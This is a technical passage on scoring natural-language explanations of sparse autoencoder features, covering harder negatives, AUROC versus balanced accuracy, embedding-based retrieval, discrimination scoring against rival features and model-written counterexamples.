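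These shifts are large compared with some differences that researchers use to judge SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs with some components frozen at or near random values scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. For GPT-2 with Mistral as the explainer, changing the negatives shifted the comparison by 0.06, twice that difference. Scores therefore depend on the choice of negatives as well as on the corpus, the sample and the explainer, which van der Ben and colleagues found to account for more variance in scores than SAE architecture.

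### What AUROC hides

AUROC depends only on the order in which the scorer ranks the contexts. *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that a badly calibrated classifier can therefore still have a high AUROC. If a scorer's log odds all rose by 10, it might answer "Yes" to every context, but its AUROC would not change.

A fall in AUROC therefore does not determine how many harder negatives the scorer would accept. Suppose 70% of a feature's activating contexts receive log odds of 2 and the other 30% receive −2. The scorer answers "Yes" whenever the log odds are above zero, so recall is 0.7. The table compares three possible sets of negatives.

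| Negatives | Log odds of every negative | AUROC | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Harder, first case | −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Harder, second case | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.35 |

AUROC falls from 1 to 0.7 in both harder cases. In the first, the scorer still rejects every negative, and AUROC falls only because some weakly activating contexts now rank below the negatives. In the second, the scorer accepts every negative. The published averages do not show which case is closer to what happened in the eight models.

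The difference between a ranking and a yes-or-no answer can be large. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) asked language models to judge whether their own answers to maths problems were correct. For Qwen2.5 on a set of school-level problems, the probability of "YES" separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.873. The same judgements had a balanced accuracy of 0.582 when reduced to yes or no. Almost all the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, but small differences among them still helped show which answers were wrong.

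The same effect could occur when a model matches texts to an explanation, although that is a different task from judging maths answers. EleutherAI's scores, which fell to about chance, were balanced accuracies, and an AUROC of 0.68 on harder negatives is compatible with a balanced accuracy close to 0.5. The two experiments may therefore disagree less than they appear to, even before accounting for the contamination in EleutherAI's negatives and the different models and dictionaries.

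AUROC also gives equal weight to all parts of the ranking, though some matter more to a user than others. In the same maths experiment, Gulati and Wunder compared the probability of "YES" with a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The classifier's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.858, but when only the most suspicious 5% of answers could be checked, it found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Someone who uses an explanation to search a corpus for a rare feature also depends on one end of the ranking, because even a low false-positive rate makes precision low when the feature is rare. They need the false-positive rate at a strict cut-off, which one could calculate from the log odds of the individual contexts, separately for random and harder negatives.

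## Finding similar sentences with text embeddings

Negatives taken from neighbouring features depend on the SAE under test, so they may be harder for one SAE than for another. A tester can reduce this dependence by computing a text embedding for every context and picking the non-activating contexts whose embeddings are closest to those of activating ones. This should work well for features that follow a topic, but it may do little for features that depend on one word and its immediate surroundings, like the one for "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

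### Retrieval in the Delphi library

EleutherAI's Delphi library offers this search as an option. Its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, describes the following process:

1. Run the model over a corpus and store the feature activations. The documentation recommends at least ten million tokens, and its example uses sequences of 256 tokens.
2. Cut the sequences into shorter contexts.
3. Compute an embedding of each activating and non-activating context. The documentation names the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns a text into 384 numbers.
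4. Build an index for fast similarity search with FAISS, a nearest-neighbour library.
5. Find the non-activating contexts most similar to the activating ones, and use them as negatives.

A user turns on the search by setting the source of non-activating examples to "FAISS". Other settings specify the encoder and the folder where Delphi saves the embeddings.

The search takes little compute. Ten million tokens make 312,500 contexts of 32 tokens, the length Paulo and colleagues used. Their embeddings take up about 480 megabytes, and comparing one query with all of them takes 120 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. Computing the embeddings takes longer, but they don't depend on the feature or the SAE, so one set can be reused for many features.

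Choosing FAISS also changes the explanations, because Delphi then switches to an explainer that is given non-activating examples as well as activating ones. A difference in scores between a run with random negatives and a run with FAISS negatives could therefore come from the explanations or the negatives. To measure the effect of the negatives alone, one has to score the same explanations on both kinds.

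The documentation gives no rule for removing duplicates, which are a bigger problem in similarity search than in random sampling. Web text is full of repeated notices and templates, and if one copy is close to the query, the others are too. Suppose 50 retrieved negatives consist of ten texts with five copies each, and the scorer gives the same answer for every copy. The test then has only ten independent cases, so at a true false-positive rate of 0.5, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.16, compared with 0.07 for 50 independent cases. A tester can avoid this by skipping any candidate that is almost identical to one already chosen.

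The documentation doesn't mention a minimum similarity either, so the difficulty of the test varies between features, as it did with EleutherAI's ten nearest neighbours.

### What the search finds for "stop"

In this example, the query is "Don't stop practising the piano, even on holiday", an activating context of the "stop" feature. The table lists five contexts that the corpus might contain and compares two faulty explanations, "the word stop" and "advice to carry on with something".

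| Context | Topic close to the query? | Does the feature fire? | Fits "the word stop"? | Fits "advice to carry on"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't stop playing scales because they are dull." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Keep practising the piano, even when you are tired." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Stop practising the piano when your wrists hurt." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "The bus stop is opposite the town hall." | No | No | Yes | No |
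| "Parliament approved the budget on Tuesday." | No | No | No | No |

An embedding search would probably rank the three sentences about music above the other two. The sentence about scales activates the feature, so it can't serve as a negative. Of the two remaining music sentences, "Keep practising the piano" is nearly a paraphrase of the query, while "Stop practising the piano" gives the opposite advice. An encoder trained to match meanings may well rank the paraphrase first.

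The paraphrase is a hard negative for the explanation "advice to carry on", which wrongly covers it, but an easy one for "the word stop". The bus stop sentence would expose the fault in "the word stop", but the search is unlikely to return it because its topic is so different. Whether a negative is hard therefore depends on the mistake in the explanation. Embedding search is good at exposing explanations that describe a topic or message when the feature responds to something more specific. It is less useful when an explanation names the right word but omits a condition on it.

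The size of this weakness depends on how much more common "stop" is among the retrieved contexts than in the corpus. With the frequencies assumed earlier, about 560 of the 312,500 contexts, or 0.18%, contain "stop" without activating the feature. If such contexts were 20 times as common among the retrieved negatives as in the corpus, they would still make up only 3.6% of the negatives, fewer than two in a sample of 50, and the explanation "the word stop" would have a balanced accuracy of 0.98. For it to score below the too-narrow explanation "stop after don't", which scores 0.8, such contexts would have to be more than 220 times as common as in the corpus. A keyword search for "stop" would find all 560.

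An encoder that largely ignores word order can help a tester find hard negatives. "Stop, don't practise tonight" and "Don't stop, practise tonight" contain the same words, but only the second activates the feature. Such an encoder places the two sentences close together, so a search that starts from the second finds the first. An encoder for finding hard negatives should be sensitive to what activating contexts and near misses share, and insensitive to the detail that separates them. For the "stop" feature, its embeddings should capture the word "stop" but not what comes before it, though sentence embeddings may capture neither.

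Evidence from another task suggests that standard encoders overlook fine differences. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses the similarity of encoded answers to estimate a language model's uncertainty. With an encoder that had no task-specific training, the average AUROC was 0.679. It rose to 0.705 when the encoder was trained to push apart answers to different questions, and to 0.759 when it was trained to push apart a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The paper's explanation for the difference is that topic alone often separates answers to different questions.

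A specially trained encoder might not retrieve better negatives. Training that pushes apart texts with the same topic but different facts would push some of the most useful near misses further from the query.

### One query or many

A tester with 30 activating contexts can search with each one separately or combine them into one query. Minder, Dumas and colleagues combined them in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They studied crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn one dictionary for two models at once. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training and looked for features specific to the chat model.

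Llama 3.3 70B wrote each explanation from 30 activating examples, ten from each third of the activation range. The scoring test used ten new examples from each third. To choose the negatives, the team joined all the activating examples into one string, embedded it with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and took the non-activating windows with the most similar embeddings.

Joining the examples works differently for features with one topic and features with several. As an approximation, treat the embedding of the joined string as the average of the separate embeddings. Suppose a feature's activating contexts cover n unrelated topics equally, with perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, eₙ. The query then points in the direction

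q = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / √n.

A context about only one of the n topics has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with the joined query q, which is 1 for one topic, 0.71 for two and 0.18 for thirty. A context that touches on all the topics equally has a similarity of 1. If the topics are piano practice and bad weather, the joined query therefore ranks a text about a rained-off concert above one about piano practice. Separate queries would rank close matches to each topic highest. The "stop" feature can fire in text about almost anything, so a joined query for it would blend unrelated subjects.

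The encoder's length limit may distort the query further. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 truncates its input to 256 word pieces. If the contexts were 32 tokens long, as in Paulo and colleagues' work, 30 of them would total about 960 tokens. Unless the team worked around the limit, the query would represent only about the first quarter of the examples. It would leave out the weak activations if the examples were ordered from strongest to weakest, or the strong ones if the order were reversed.

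Minder and colleagues call their test strictly harder than one with random negatives. This is probably true for most features in their study, since many concern the subject of a conversation, such as a request for harmful instructions or a false statement by the user. It need not be true for every feature. If the explanation is "the word stop", for example, "Keep practising the piano" is no harder to reject than a random sentence.

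Random negatives would have been a poor choice for these features for another reason. About 40% of the chat-specific features in one of the crosscoders fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. The crosscoders' training text was half web pages and half conversations. If random negatives came from the same mix, a scorer could reject about half of them just because they contain no such markers, even if the explanation did not distinguish one conversation from another. A search for similar text should return more conversations, so the scorer would have to use the rest of the explanation.

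The team used the test to compare two crosscoders, scoring 3,176 features from each. One was trained with a penalty on activation size, which can make a feature look specific to the chat model when the original model also represents the concept. The features most affected by this problem had significantly lower detection scores. The other crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, showed no such pattern. These comparisons all use retrieved negatives, so they measure how features differ under the harder test, but not how much scores would fall if retrieved negatives replaced random ones.

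### Checking what the search returns

The best matches for a query are also the contexts most likely to activate the feature. Document retrieval has a similar problem, since an unmarked passage may be a correct answer, so developers avoid the top-ranked passages. BGE's *Hard Negatives*, a tutorial for a family of embedding models, retrieves 15 passages for a scientific claim, skips the first five and uses the rest as negatives, except for the known answer. The BGE project's own code draws 15 negatives at random from roughly ranks 10 to 210. SBERT's *hard negatives*, the documentation of a library for sentence embeddings, describes a tool with margin settings that can exclude candidates too similar to the query compared with the known positive.

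These rules lower the risk of unmarked positives but also discard the closest genuine negatives. With the "stop" feature, skipping the first five results or applying a margin might remove "Stop, don't practise tonight", one of the most informative negatives in the corpus.

Someone scoring an SAE feature can avoid this loss by going down the ranking from the top and discarding only the contexts where the feature fires. Delphi already stores the activations, so this check doesn't require running the model again.

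The check should use the activations from the context's original position in the text. Suppose a passage contains "don't stop" and is split into two contexts between those words. When the model reads the whole passage, the feature fires on "stop", the first word of the second context. When the model reads the second context alone, the feature doesn't fire. Both results are correct for the text the model received, but mixing them would label the same context both activating and non-activating. A tester who prefers the second result can run every context separately, including the activating ones.

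### Text similarity and feature similarity

Choosing negatives by text similarity gives different results from choosing them by decoder similarity, because text embeddings come from a separate encoder that doesn't use the model under study.

Minder and colleagues found one chat feature that fires on requests for harmful instructions and another that fires on unethical content based on stereotypes. The stereotype feature has an activation of 47.9 on a message expressing dislike of French people and zero on a question about how to build a bomb. The explanation "harmful or offensive messages" is too broad for this feature because it also covers the bomb question.

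An embedding search starting from the message about French people would favour texts about France, nationalities or disliking people. It might find a compliment to the French, which would test whether the explanation requires hostility. It probably wouldn't find the bomb question, which is on a different topic. Selecting by decoder direction could find that question if the two features are neighbours, which they may be because both concern messages the chat model should treat with caution. But this method would find the compliment only if a neighbouring feature fires on it.

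A tester can also find near misses using the feature's own activation values. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests descriptions on 64-token windows. A window is activating if the feature's value exceeds a threshold τ at any token. Each test contains 20 activating windows, 10 windows with zero activation and 10 near misses, in which the feature's highest value is presumably above zero but does not reach τ. Claude Sonnet 5 is both the explainer and the scorer. The windows shown to the explainer come from a different corpus, so they don't include any test windows.

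For the "stop" feature, this method could work better than embeddings. The word "stop" alone may raise the feature's value part of the way, and "don't" or "won't" may raise it the rest. If so, the near misses would include windows that contain bus stops or orders to stop, whatever their topic. If all ten near misses contained "stop" and none of the zero-activation windows did, half the negatives would be hard and "the word stop" would score 0.75. However, some windows just below the threshold may be real but faint examples of the concept, and the test would then penalise a good explanation for matching them.

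| How the tester finds negatives | What they share with activating contexts | What the search may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | Topic and general meaning | Contexts with the same word or grammar but another topic |
| Decoder directions | A concept that the SAE represents in a similar way | Near misses on which no neighbouring feature fires |
| Keyword search | Particular words | Paraphrases, and features that follow a topic or tone |
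| Activation just below the threshold | Whatever partly activates the feature | Contexts that fit the explanation but leave the feature at zero |

The last gap in the table is serious because a context that fits the explanation but leaves the feature at zero is the clearest evidence that the explanation is too broad. An embedding search can find such contexts, since it doesn't depend on how strongly the feature responds. A tester who doesn't know what kind of feature they are testing can draw some negatives from each method and report a separate false-positive rate for each, since an average over all the negatives would hide any difference. A high rate for keyword matches but not for embedding matches would suggest that the explanation omits a condition on a word. The opposite pattern would suggest that it describes a topic too loosely.

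### Close negatives and explanations in parts

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and fail to allow for polysemantic features, which fire on several unrelated things. To address the first problem, they test explanations on close negatives, which are non-activating sentences chosen by similarity to make a faulty explanation easier to falsify. To address the second, they introduce explanations written as a structured set of components instead of a single description. A tree-based explainer refines the explanations over several rounds.

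Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that the structured format and the tree-based explainer each improve explanation quality, and that the similarity-based test exposes biases in existing interpretability methods. Their complaint about breadth suggests a bias towards recall, as the arithmetic for rare features predicts.

The feature for buffers, "buff" and Buffy that Paulo and colleagues described shows why components could help. A single phrase has to choose between buffers, which leaves out the television character, and something vague enough to cover everything. A list can name each case precisely. If the components are C₁ to Cₖ and a context fits the explanation when it fits any of them, then

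recall ≥ the highest recall of any component, and FPR ≤ FPR(C₁) + … + FPR(Cₖ).

Adding a component can therefore never lower recall, but it can raise the false-positive rate, though with random negatives the rise is usually too small to notice. Twenty components that each wrongly cover 0.1% of non-activating text raise the false-positive rate to at most 2%, which lowers balanced accuracy by at most 0.01. Maximising such a score favours adding components, even wrong ones, whenever they might match another activating context. Close negatives are therefore even more important for explanations with several components than for single descriptions.

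Close negatives also help a search through possible explanations. A tree search revises one explanation in several ways, revises the most promising versions again, and so on. Suppose an explainer starts with "the word stop", and the scorer applies every explanation without mistakes. Among the non-activating contexts with that word, 40% use it as a noun, as in "bus stop", another 40% are commands such as "stop the car", and the remaining 20% have a different negation, as in "never stop".

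| Explanation | Recall | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, all negatives contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 1 | 0.9991 | 0.5 |
| "stop" as a verb | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.7 |
| "stop" after any negation | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.9 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On random negatives, the starting explanation scores within 0.001 of perfect. With 100 such negatives, it would usually get the same score as the next two explanations in the table, so the scores would give no reason to continue the search. On the close negatives, each step towards the correct condition raises the score.

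Keeping several candidate explanations during revision can also help. An explainer that keeps only the best revision would drop "stop after don't", which scores 0.8, in favour of "stop after any negation", which scores 0.9. But the lower-scoring version needs only one more component, "stop after won't", to become correct. The final score must use a separate set of negatives, because revisions can make an explanation exclude the particular contexts they were based on without getting the general condition right.

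Components could also improve the search for negatives. A joined query for a polysemantic feature lies between the feature's unrelated meanings, as in the calculation above, and may overlook near misses to each one. A tester could instead group the activating contexts by the component they fit and search separately for each group, looking for near misses to Buffy among texts about television and near misses to buffers elsewhere.

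Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also analysed how the complexity and polysemanticity of features change across a model's layers. These changes affect which negatives are hard. Hard negatives need to match in wording for a layer whose features mostly respond to single words, and in topic for a layer whose features respond to subjects. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, later tried to falsify features that appear to represent reasoning.

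## Discrimination scoring: can an explanation tell its feature from a rival?

An explanation may describe its feature correctly and describe dozens of other features just as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. McCann proposes testing each explanation against specific rival features that fire on much the same text, rather than against similar sentences in general. The proposal is based on a count of how often human annotators reused a description. McCann did not run the proposed test on any feature, so its effect on real explanations is unknown.

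### 722 features with 235 annotations

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched for the features a language model relies on in a given task and described each in a few words. McCann counted identical descriptions among those published for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Annotated features | 722 |
| Different annotations | 235 |
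| Annotations that belong to a single feature | 129 |
| Features that share their annotation with at least one other | 593 (82.1%) |
| Features that share it with at least nine others | 291 (40.3%) |
| Features annotated "plural nouns" | 101 |

An annotation covers 3.07 features on average, but this counts each annotation once, so the 129 that cover only one feature lower the average. A feature picked at random shares its annotation with more than 20 others on average.

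McCann's total is 24 short of the 746 features the corpus should contain (470 from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, minus one duplicate). Even if the missing features all had unique annotations, about 79% of features would still share theirs.

McCann also measures how far an annotation narrows down which feature it belongs to. Let N be the number of features and n_a the number that carry annotation a. The information that annotations give about a feature's identity is

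I = log₂ N − Σ_a (n_a / N) · log₂ n_a.

The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. The sum is the average uncertainty that remains after someone reads the annotation. A unique annotation leaves none, while "plural nouns", which 101 features share, leaves log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. The average is 2.85 bits, the same as choosing at random among about seven features, so annotations supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%. The "plural nouns" features alone account for about a third of the remaining uncertainty.

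McCann claims in the paper's abstract that ignoring collision inflates reported interpretability by roughly a third of the bits needed to identify a feature. But detection scores are not measured in bits, and McCann gives no way to convert them to bits.

The features are not a random sample either, because Marks and colleagues looked for ones that affect a model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are", or that help a classifier separate biographies of professors from those of nurses. Many of the features concern plural nouns, as one would expect, since a model has to track whether the subject is plural to choose between "is" and "are".

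Counting only identical annotations overstates the overlap between features in some cases and understates it in others. The annotators added notes to 70 features, and those for "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific text and multiple languages, so the annotators had seen differences that the short annotation leaves out. On the other hand, "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three annotations, although they seem to mean the same thing. Together they cover 41 features.

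Many of the shared annotations would not confuse anyone, because a feature belongs to one layer of one model and a person using it knows which. Of the 106 annotations that occur more than once, 60 occur in at least two layers. "Plural nouns" occurs in both models, at 18 combinations of layer and component (a component is a part of a layer, such as its attention output). McCann takes this as evidence that the annotation covers many different things, but concedes that some repetition of this kind may be harmless. A model may well represent plural nouns at several layers. Annotations like "she" are better evidence. "She" covers ten features at a single layer and component, so their location doesn't help to tell them apart.

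### How the score works

Discrimination scoring has five steps:

1. Run the model over a reference corpus and record where each feature fires.
2. Find the k features whose activations overlap most with those of the feature under test. These are its rivals.
3. For each rival, draw m pairs of contexts. Only the tested feature fires in one context of the pair, and only the rival fires in the other.
4. Give the scorer the explanation and one context at a time. The scorer returns a probability that the feature fires.
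5. Calculate the share of pairs in which the tested feature's context receives the higher probability, and average this share over the rivals.

McCann measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of times two features fire together divided by the number of times at least one of them fires. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) gives the formula for SAE features i and j as

J_ij = n_ij / (n_ii + n_jj − n_ij),

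where n_ij is the number of times they fire together and n_ii the number of times feature i fires. The similarity is 1 if they always fire together and 0 if they never do.

For example, a feature might fire on plural nouns for people, such as "nurses", in 300 contexts of the reference corpus. Rival A fires on plural nouns for things in 400 contexts, 200 of which also activate the tested feature, so its Jaccard similarity to the tested feature is 200 / (300 + 400 − 200) = 0.4. Rival B fires on singular nouns for people in 350 contexts and shares 150 with the tested feature, so its similarity is 150 / (300 + 350 − 150) = 0.3. The table shows four invented pairs for each rival, with the probabilities that a scorer might return for the explanation "plural nouns".

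| Rival | Only the tested feature fires | Only the rival fires | Tested feature's context higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The nurses went home early." 0.91 | "The tables arrived broken." 0.88 | Yes |
| A | "Two sailors waved at us." 0.90 | "She sharpened the knives." 0.90 | Tie |
| A | "My cousins live in Leeds." 0.86 | "All the windows were open." 0.93 | No |
| A | "Students must register." 0.90 | "He collects stamps." 0.90 | Tie |
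| B | "The judges left the room." 0.92 | "The judge left the room." 0.06 | Yes |
| B | "Farmers blocked the road." 0.89 | "A farmer blocked the road." 0.09 | Yes |
| B | "We thanked the drivers." 0.87 | "The driver was late." 0.05 | Yes |
| B | "Her uncles are tall." 0.85 | "The nurse moved the chairs." 0.91 | No |

Using the explanation, the scorer gets one of four pairs right against rival A and three of four against rival B, so the explanation's discrimination score is ½(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.5. With the more precise "plural nouns for people", the scorer would get all eight right if it made no mistakes. The separate results are more useful than the average because they show that the explanation distinguishes plural from singular but not people from things.

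McCann writes that an explanation true of both features should score about 0.5, but that holds only if ties count as half a success, as they do in AUROC. McCann's formula counts a tie as a failure. A scorer that answers only yes or no would give both contexts the same answer in every pair with rival A, so "plural nouns" would score 0 against that rival. If ties count as half, the score in the example rises to 0.625.

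McCann suggests eight rivals with four pairs each and estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. That seems too high. The 32 pairs contain 64 contexts, fewer than the 200 per feature in Paulo and colleagues' main detection test. Scoring the 64 contexts one at a time takes 64 prompts, while scoring 200 in groups of five takes 40. But with only 32 pairs, the score for a single feature is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.09 if the true score is 0.5 and the pairs are independent.

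The closest available measurement is Delisle and Tan's average AUROC of 0.68 for random features on harder negatives. Their activating contexts could include some where the neighbouring feature also fired. McCann's pairs exclude such contexts, so a discrimination score for the same explanations could be higher or lower.

### What the proposition proves

McCann argues that detection scoring cannot register collision, and supports this with a proposition. If two features have the same explanation and fire on exactly the same test contexts, any score that depends only on the explanation and on where the feature fires must be equal for both. The proposition is correct, and McCann calls it trivial in form.

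Discrimination scoring also fails when f and g fire on the same contexts in the corpus, because no context activates only one of them and step 3 finds no pairs. A larger corpus might contain such contexts, but a detection test could then use them too. If f and g fire together on all text, a correct description of when f fires also correctly describes when g fires, so no test of this kind could or should separate them.

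If f and g fire on different contexts, their shared explanation must be wrong about one of them wherever only one fires. A detection test penalises that error if it includes such contexts. A collision between such features therefore always involves an imprecise explanation, although McCann presents collision as independent of the excessive breadth that Ma and colleagues criticised. McCann's contribution is a way to find the contexts that expose the imprecision.

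Even random negatives would expose some of the imprecision in McCann's main example. Suppose that 60% of contexts contain a plural noun, and that a feature fires only on plural nouns in algebra, in 1% of contexts. The explanation "plural nouns" then wrongly matches 59 of every 99 non-activating contexts, and its balanced accuracy is 0.70. McCann imagines a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns". For the explanation to score that high with perfect recall, the feature would have to fire in about 56% of contexts. That is nearly every context with a plural noun, so two such features would hardly differ. Random negatives are a much weaker check on explanations that name something rare, like "the word stop".

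### Choosing rivals by co-activation

EleutherAI chose neighbours by decoder direction and McCann chose them by Jaccard similarity, and the two methods can select quite different features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither kind of similarity constrains the other. Two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even in an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly. The first case occurs in the paper's idealised model of feature splitting, where the split features share a direction but divide the inputs among them.

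In real SAEs the two usually go together, though *The Geometry of Concepts* reports a weaker relation in a model's first layer than in a later one.

The features that Jaccard similarity misses are often the ones that an overly broad explanation also fits. In the earlier example, the feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" fires in 200 contexts out of a million. Suppose a second feature fires on bus stops and similar nouns in 720 contexts, two of which also activate the first. Their Jaccard similarity is 2 / 918, or about 0.002. Suppose a third feature fires on "don't" before any verb, in 5,000 contexts that include 120 of the first feature's. Its similarity to the first is 120 / 5,080, or about 0.024, so Jaccard similarity ranks it well above the bus stop feature as a rival.

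The explanation "the word stop" scores perfectly against this rival, because the contexts where only the tested feature fires contain "won't stop" and those where only the rival fires contain phrases like "don't worry". It would do no better than guessing against the bus stop feature, so whether this bad explanation passes depends on the choice of rival. McCann expects different ways of choosing rivals to rank explanations similarly but has not tested this.

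Very high similarity can also prevent the tester from forming any pairs. If one feature fires on all plural nouns and another only on plural nouns in algebra, the algebra feature never fires alone. McCann gives no rule for such cases. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 between closely related features as a sign of possible redundancy. It reports around 1,700 such features in an SAE for CLIP and around 700 in one for DINO, both image models. It also notes that very similar features are hard to distinguish automatically from redundant ones.

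### Dividing by the number of features that share an explanation

McCann also offers a correction that needs no further calls to a scorer:

adjusted score = detection score / number of features with the same explanation.

A detection score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.95 / 101, or about 0.009, which is much too severe a penalty. An accurate explanation that two features share could not score above 0.5, while a worthless but unique explanation would still score about 0.5, the level expected by chance. The penalty also grows with the number of features in the collection, even if the explanation and the feature stay the same.

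Some explanations shared by several features may be accurate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes distinct features with nearly identical decoder directions, and reports that the features contributing most to a model's activations are the most redundant. If such features also fire on the same text, they should have the same explanation, and the duplication is a flaw in the SAE.

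The correction counts identical strings, so a change of wording avoids it. An explainer that writes "nouns in the plural" for one of the 101 features would restore its score to 0.95 without describing the feature any better. Explainers that write whole phrases may seldom repeat themselves exactly. The annotations in McCann's corpus average three words, while the example from Paulo and colleagues quoted earlier, about feminine pronouns and nouns, has nine. McCann expects collisions to be at least as common among machine-written explanations, but counting identical strings could make them look rarer.

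*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the text embeddings of explanations. For 2,000 features of Llama-3.1-8B, the team took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar decoder directions and calculated the share whose explanations were among the 10% most similar. If explanations were unrelated to decoder directions, this share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for the default explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, 6.7% for explanations by Claude and 3.7% for an explainer that the team trained. In one pair, Neuronpedia describes an HTML and CSS feature as technical terms related to web development, and a database code feature as technical terms related to databases. The wording differs, so McCann's correction would not penalise either explanation.

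However, this measure covers only features that are far apart. When two features have similar directions, He and colleagues regard similar explanations as reasonable. One such pair concerns the verb "has" and the forms "have" and "had". Discrimination scoring would show whether the explanations of such a pair separate the two features.

### Anthropic's sorting test of 2024

Almost two years before McCann's proposal, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024, *Circuits Updates*) tested whether a language model could use examples to tell features apart. They had noticed that SAEs contain clusters of closely related features that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts. In their sorting test, the model saw the strongest activating examples of two features, then chose which feature was more likely to fire on a further example.

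The scorer used examples instead of explanations, so the test measured how distinguishable the features were. It also had examples from both features, whereas McCann's scorer gets one explanation and no information about the rival. A scorer given examples of plural nouns for people and plural nouns for things can easily match "She sharpened the knives" to the right feature, but the explanation "plural nouns" doesn't help because it fits both. If a scorer can distinguish two features using their examples but not using the explanation, the explanation probably omits a difference that the examples show.

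The same update describes a contrastive test that used pairs of sentences generated from a prompt. One sentence involved a concept, such as photosynthesis or the taste of coffee, and the other was meant to leave it out but be as similar as possible otherwise. When a feature fired on only one sentence in a pair, the scorer read examples of the feature and predicted which sentence that was. The researchers wanted to catch cases such as a "flower" feature that fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

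Anthropic then used both tests to compare six kinds of SAE, with Claude 3 Haiku as the scorer. The standard SAE had about 260,000 features, and the sorting test used randomly selected pairs of them. Two random features from such a large dictionary will rarely be related, so this version mostly avoided the clusters of related features that had motivated the test. The newer kinds of SAE scored better than the standard one, but the team thought its tests were probably not precise enough to rank the newer kinds against each other.

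## Counterexamples written to break an explanation

The negatives discussed so far all come from a corpus, which may not contain the text that would expose a particular mistake. A tester can instead ask a language model to write that text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on features that seemed to detect reasoning. Many of these features also fired on ordinary text with a few typical words inserted. The team tested 248 of the remaining features on model-written texts and found no genuine reasoning features. This is good evidence that "reasoning" is a poor explanation for these features, although the model that wrote the texts also judged which of them contained reasoning.

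### Writing a text and running the model

The method has three steps:

1. A writer model reads the explanation, usually together with some activating contexts.
2. It writes a text that fits the explanation but may leave the feature inactive, or one that does not fit but may activate it.
3. The tester runs the subject model on the text and records whether the feature fires.

The table shows how this could work for the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

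| Explanation under test | Written text | Fits the explanation? | Does the feature fire? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | "Please do stop the car." | Yes | No | Too broad |
| "stop" after "don't" | "The rain won't stop." | No | Yes | Too narrow |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "I never stop for lunch." | No | No | No fault found |

Running the subject model establishes whether the feature activates on a text, so a failed attempt at a counterexample wastes a little compute but does not put a wrong answer into the test. The run cannot establish whether the text fits the explanation, which is easy to decide for "the word stop" and much harder for "reasoning".

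### Choosing the candidates

Models that solve problems step by step tend to use words such as "wait" or "let me". Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) hypothesised in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that such words mark moments of reasoning inside the model, and looked for SAE features active at those moments. Other researchers compare activations on reasoning text and ordinary text, then interpret the features whose activations differ most as reasoning features.

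Ma and colleagues chose their candidates by such a comparison. Their reasoning texts came from two collections, one of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of 6,000 questions and answers on many subjects. Their non-reasoning texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

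d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation.

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, they kept up to 100 features with the highest d. Across the 14 combinations in the main experiments, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

The texts from the Pile serve as random negatives here. They differ from worked solutions in topic, wording and style as well as in reasoning, so a feature for the phrase "First, I need to" can score as well as a feature for reasoning. The candidates also did not separate the two groups very sharply. When the team ranked the features of one Gemma 3 model by AUROC instead, the top 100 averaged 0.667, so a reasoning text activated such a feature more strongly than an ordinary text only about two times in three.

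### Inserting cue words

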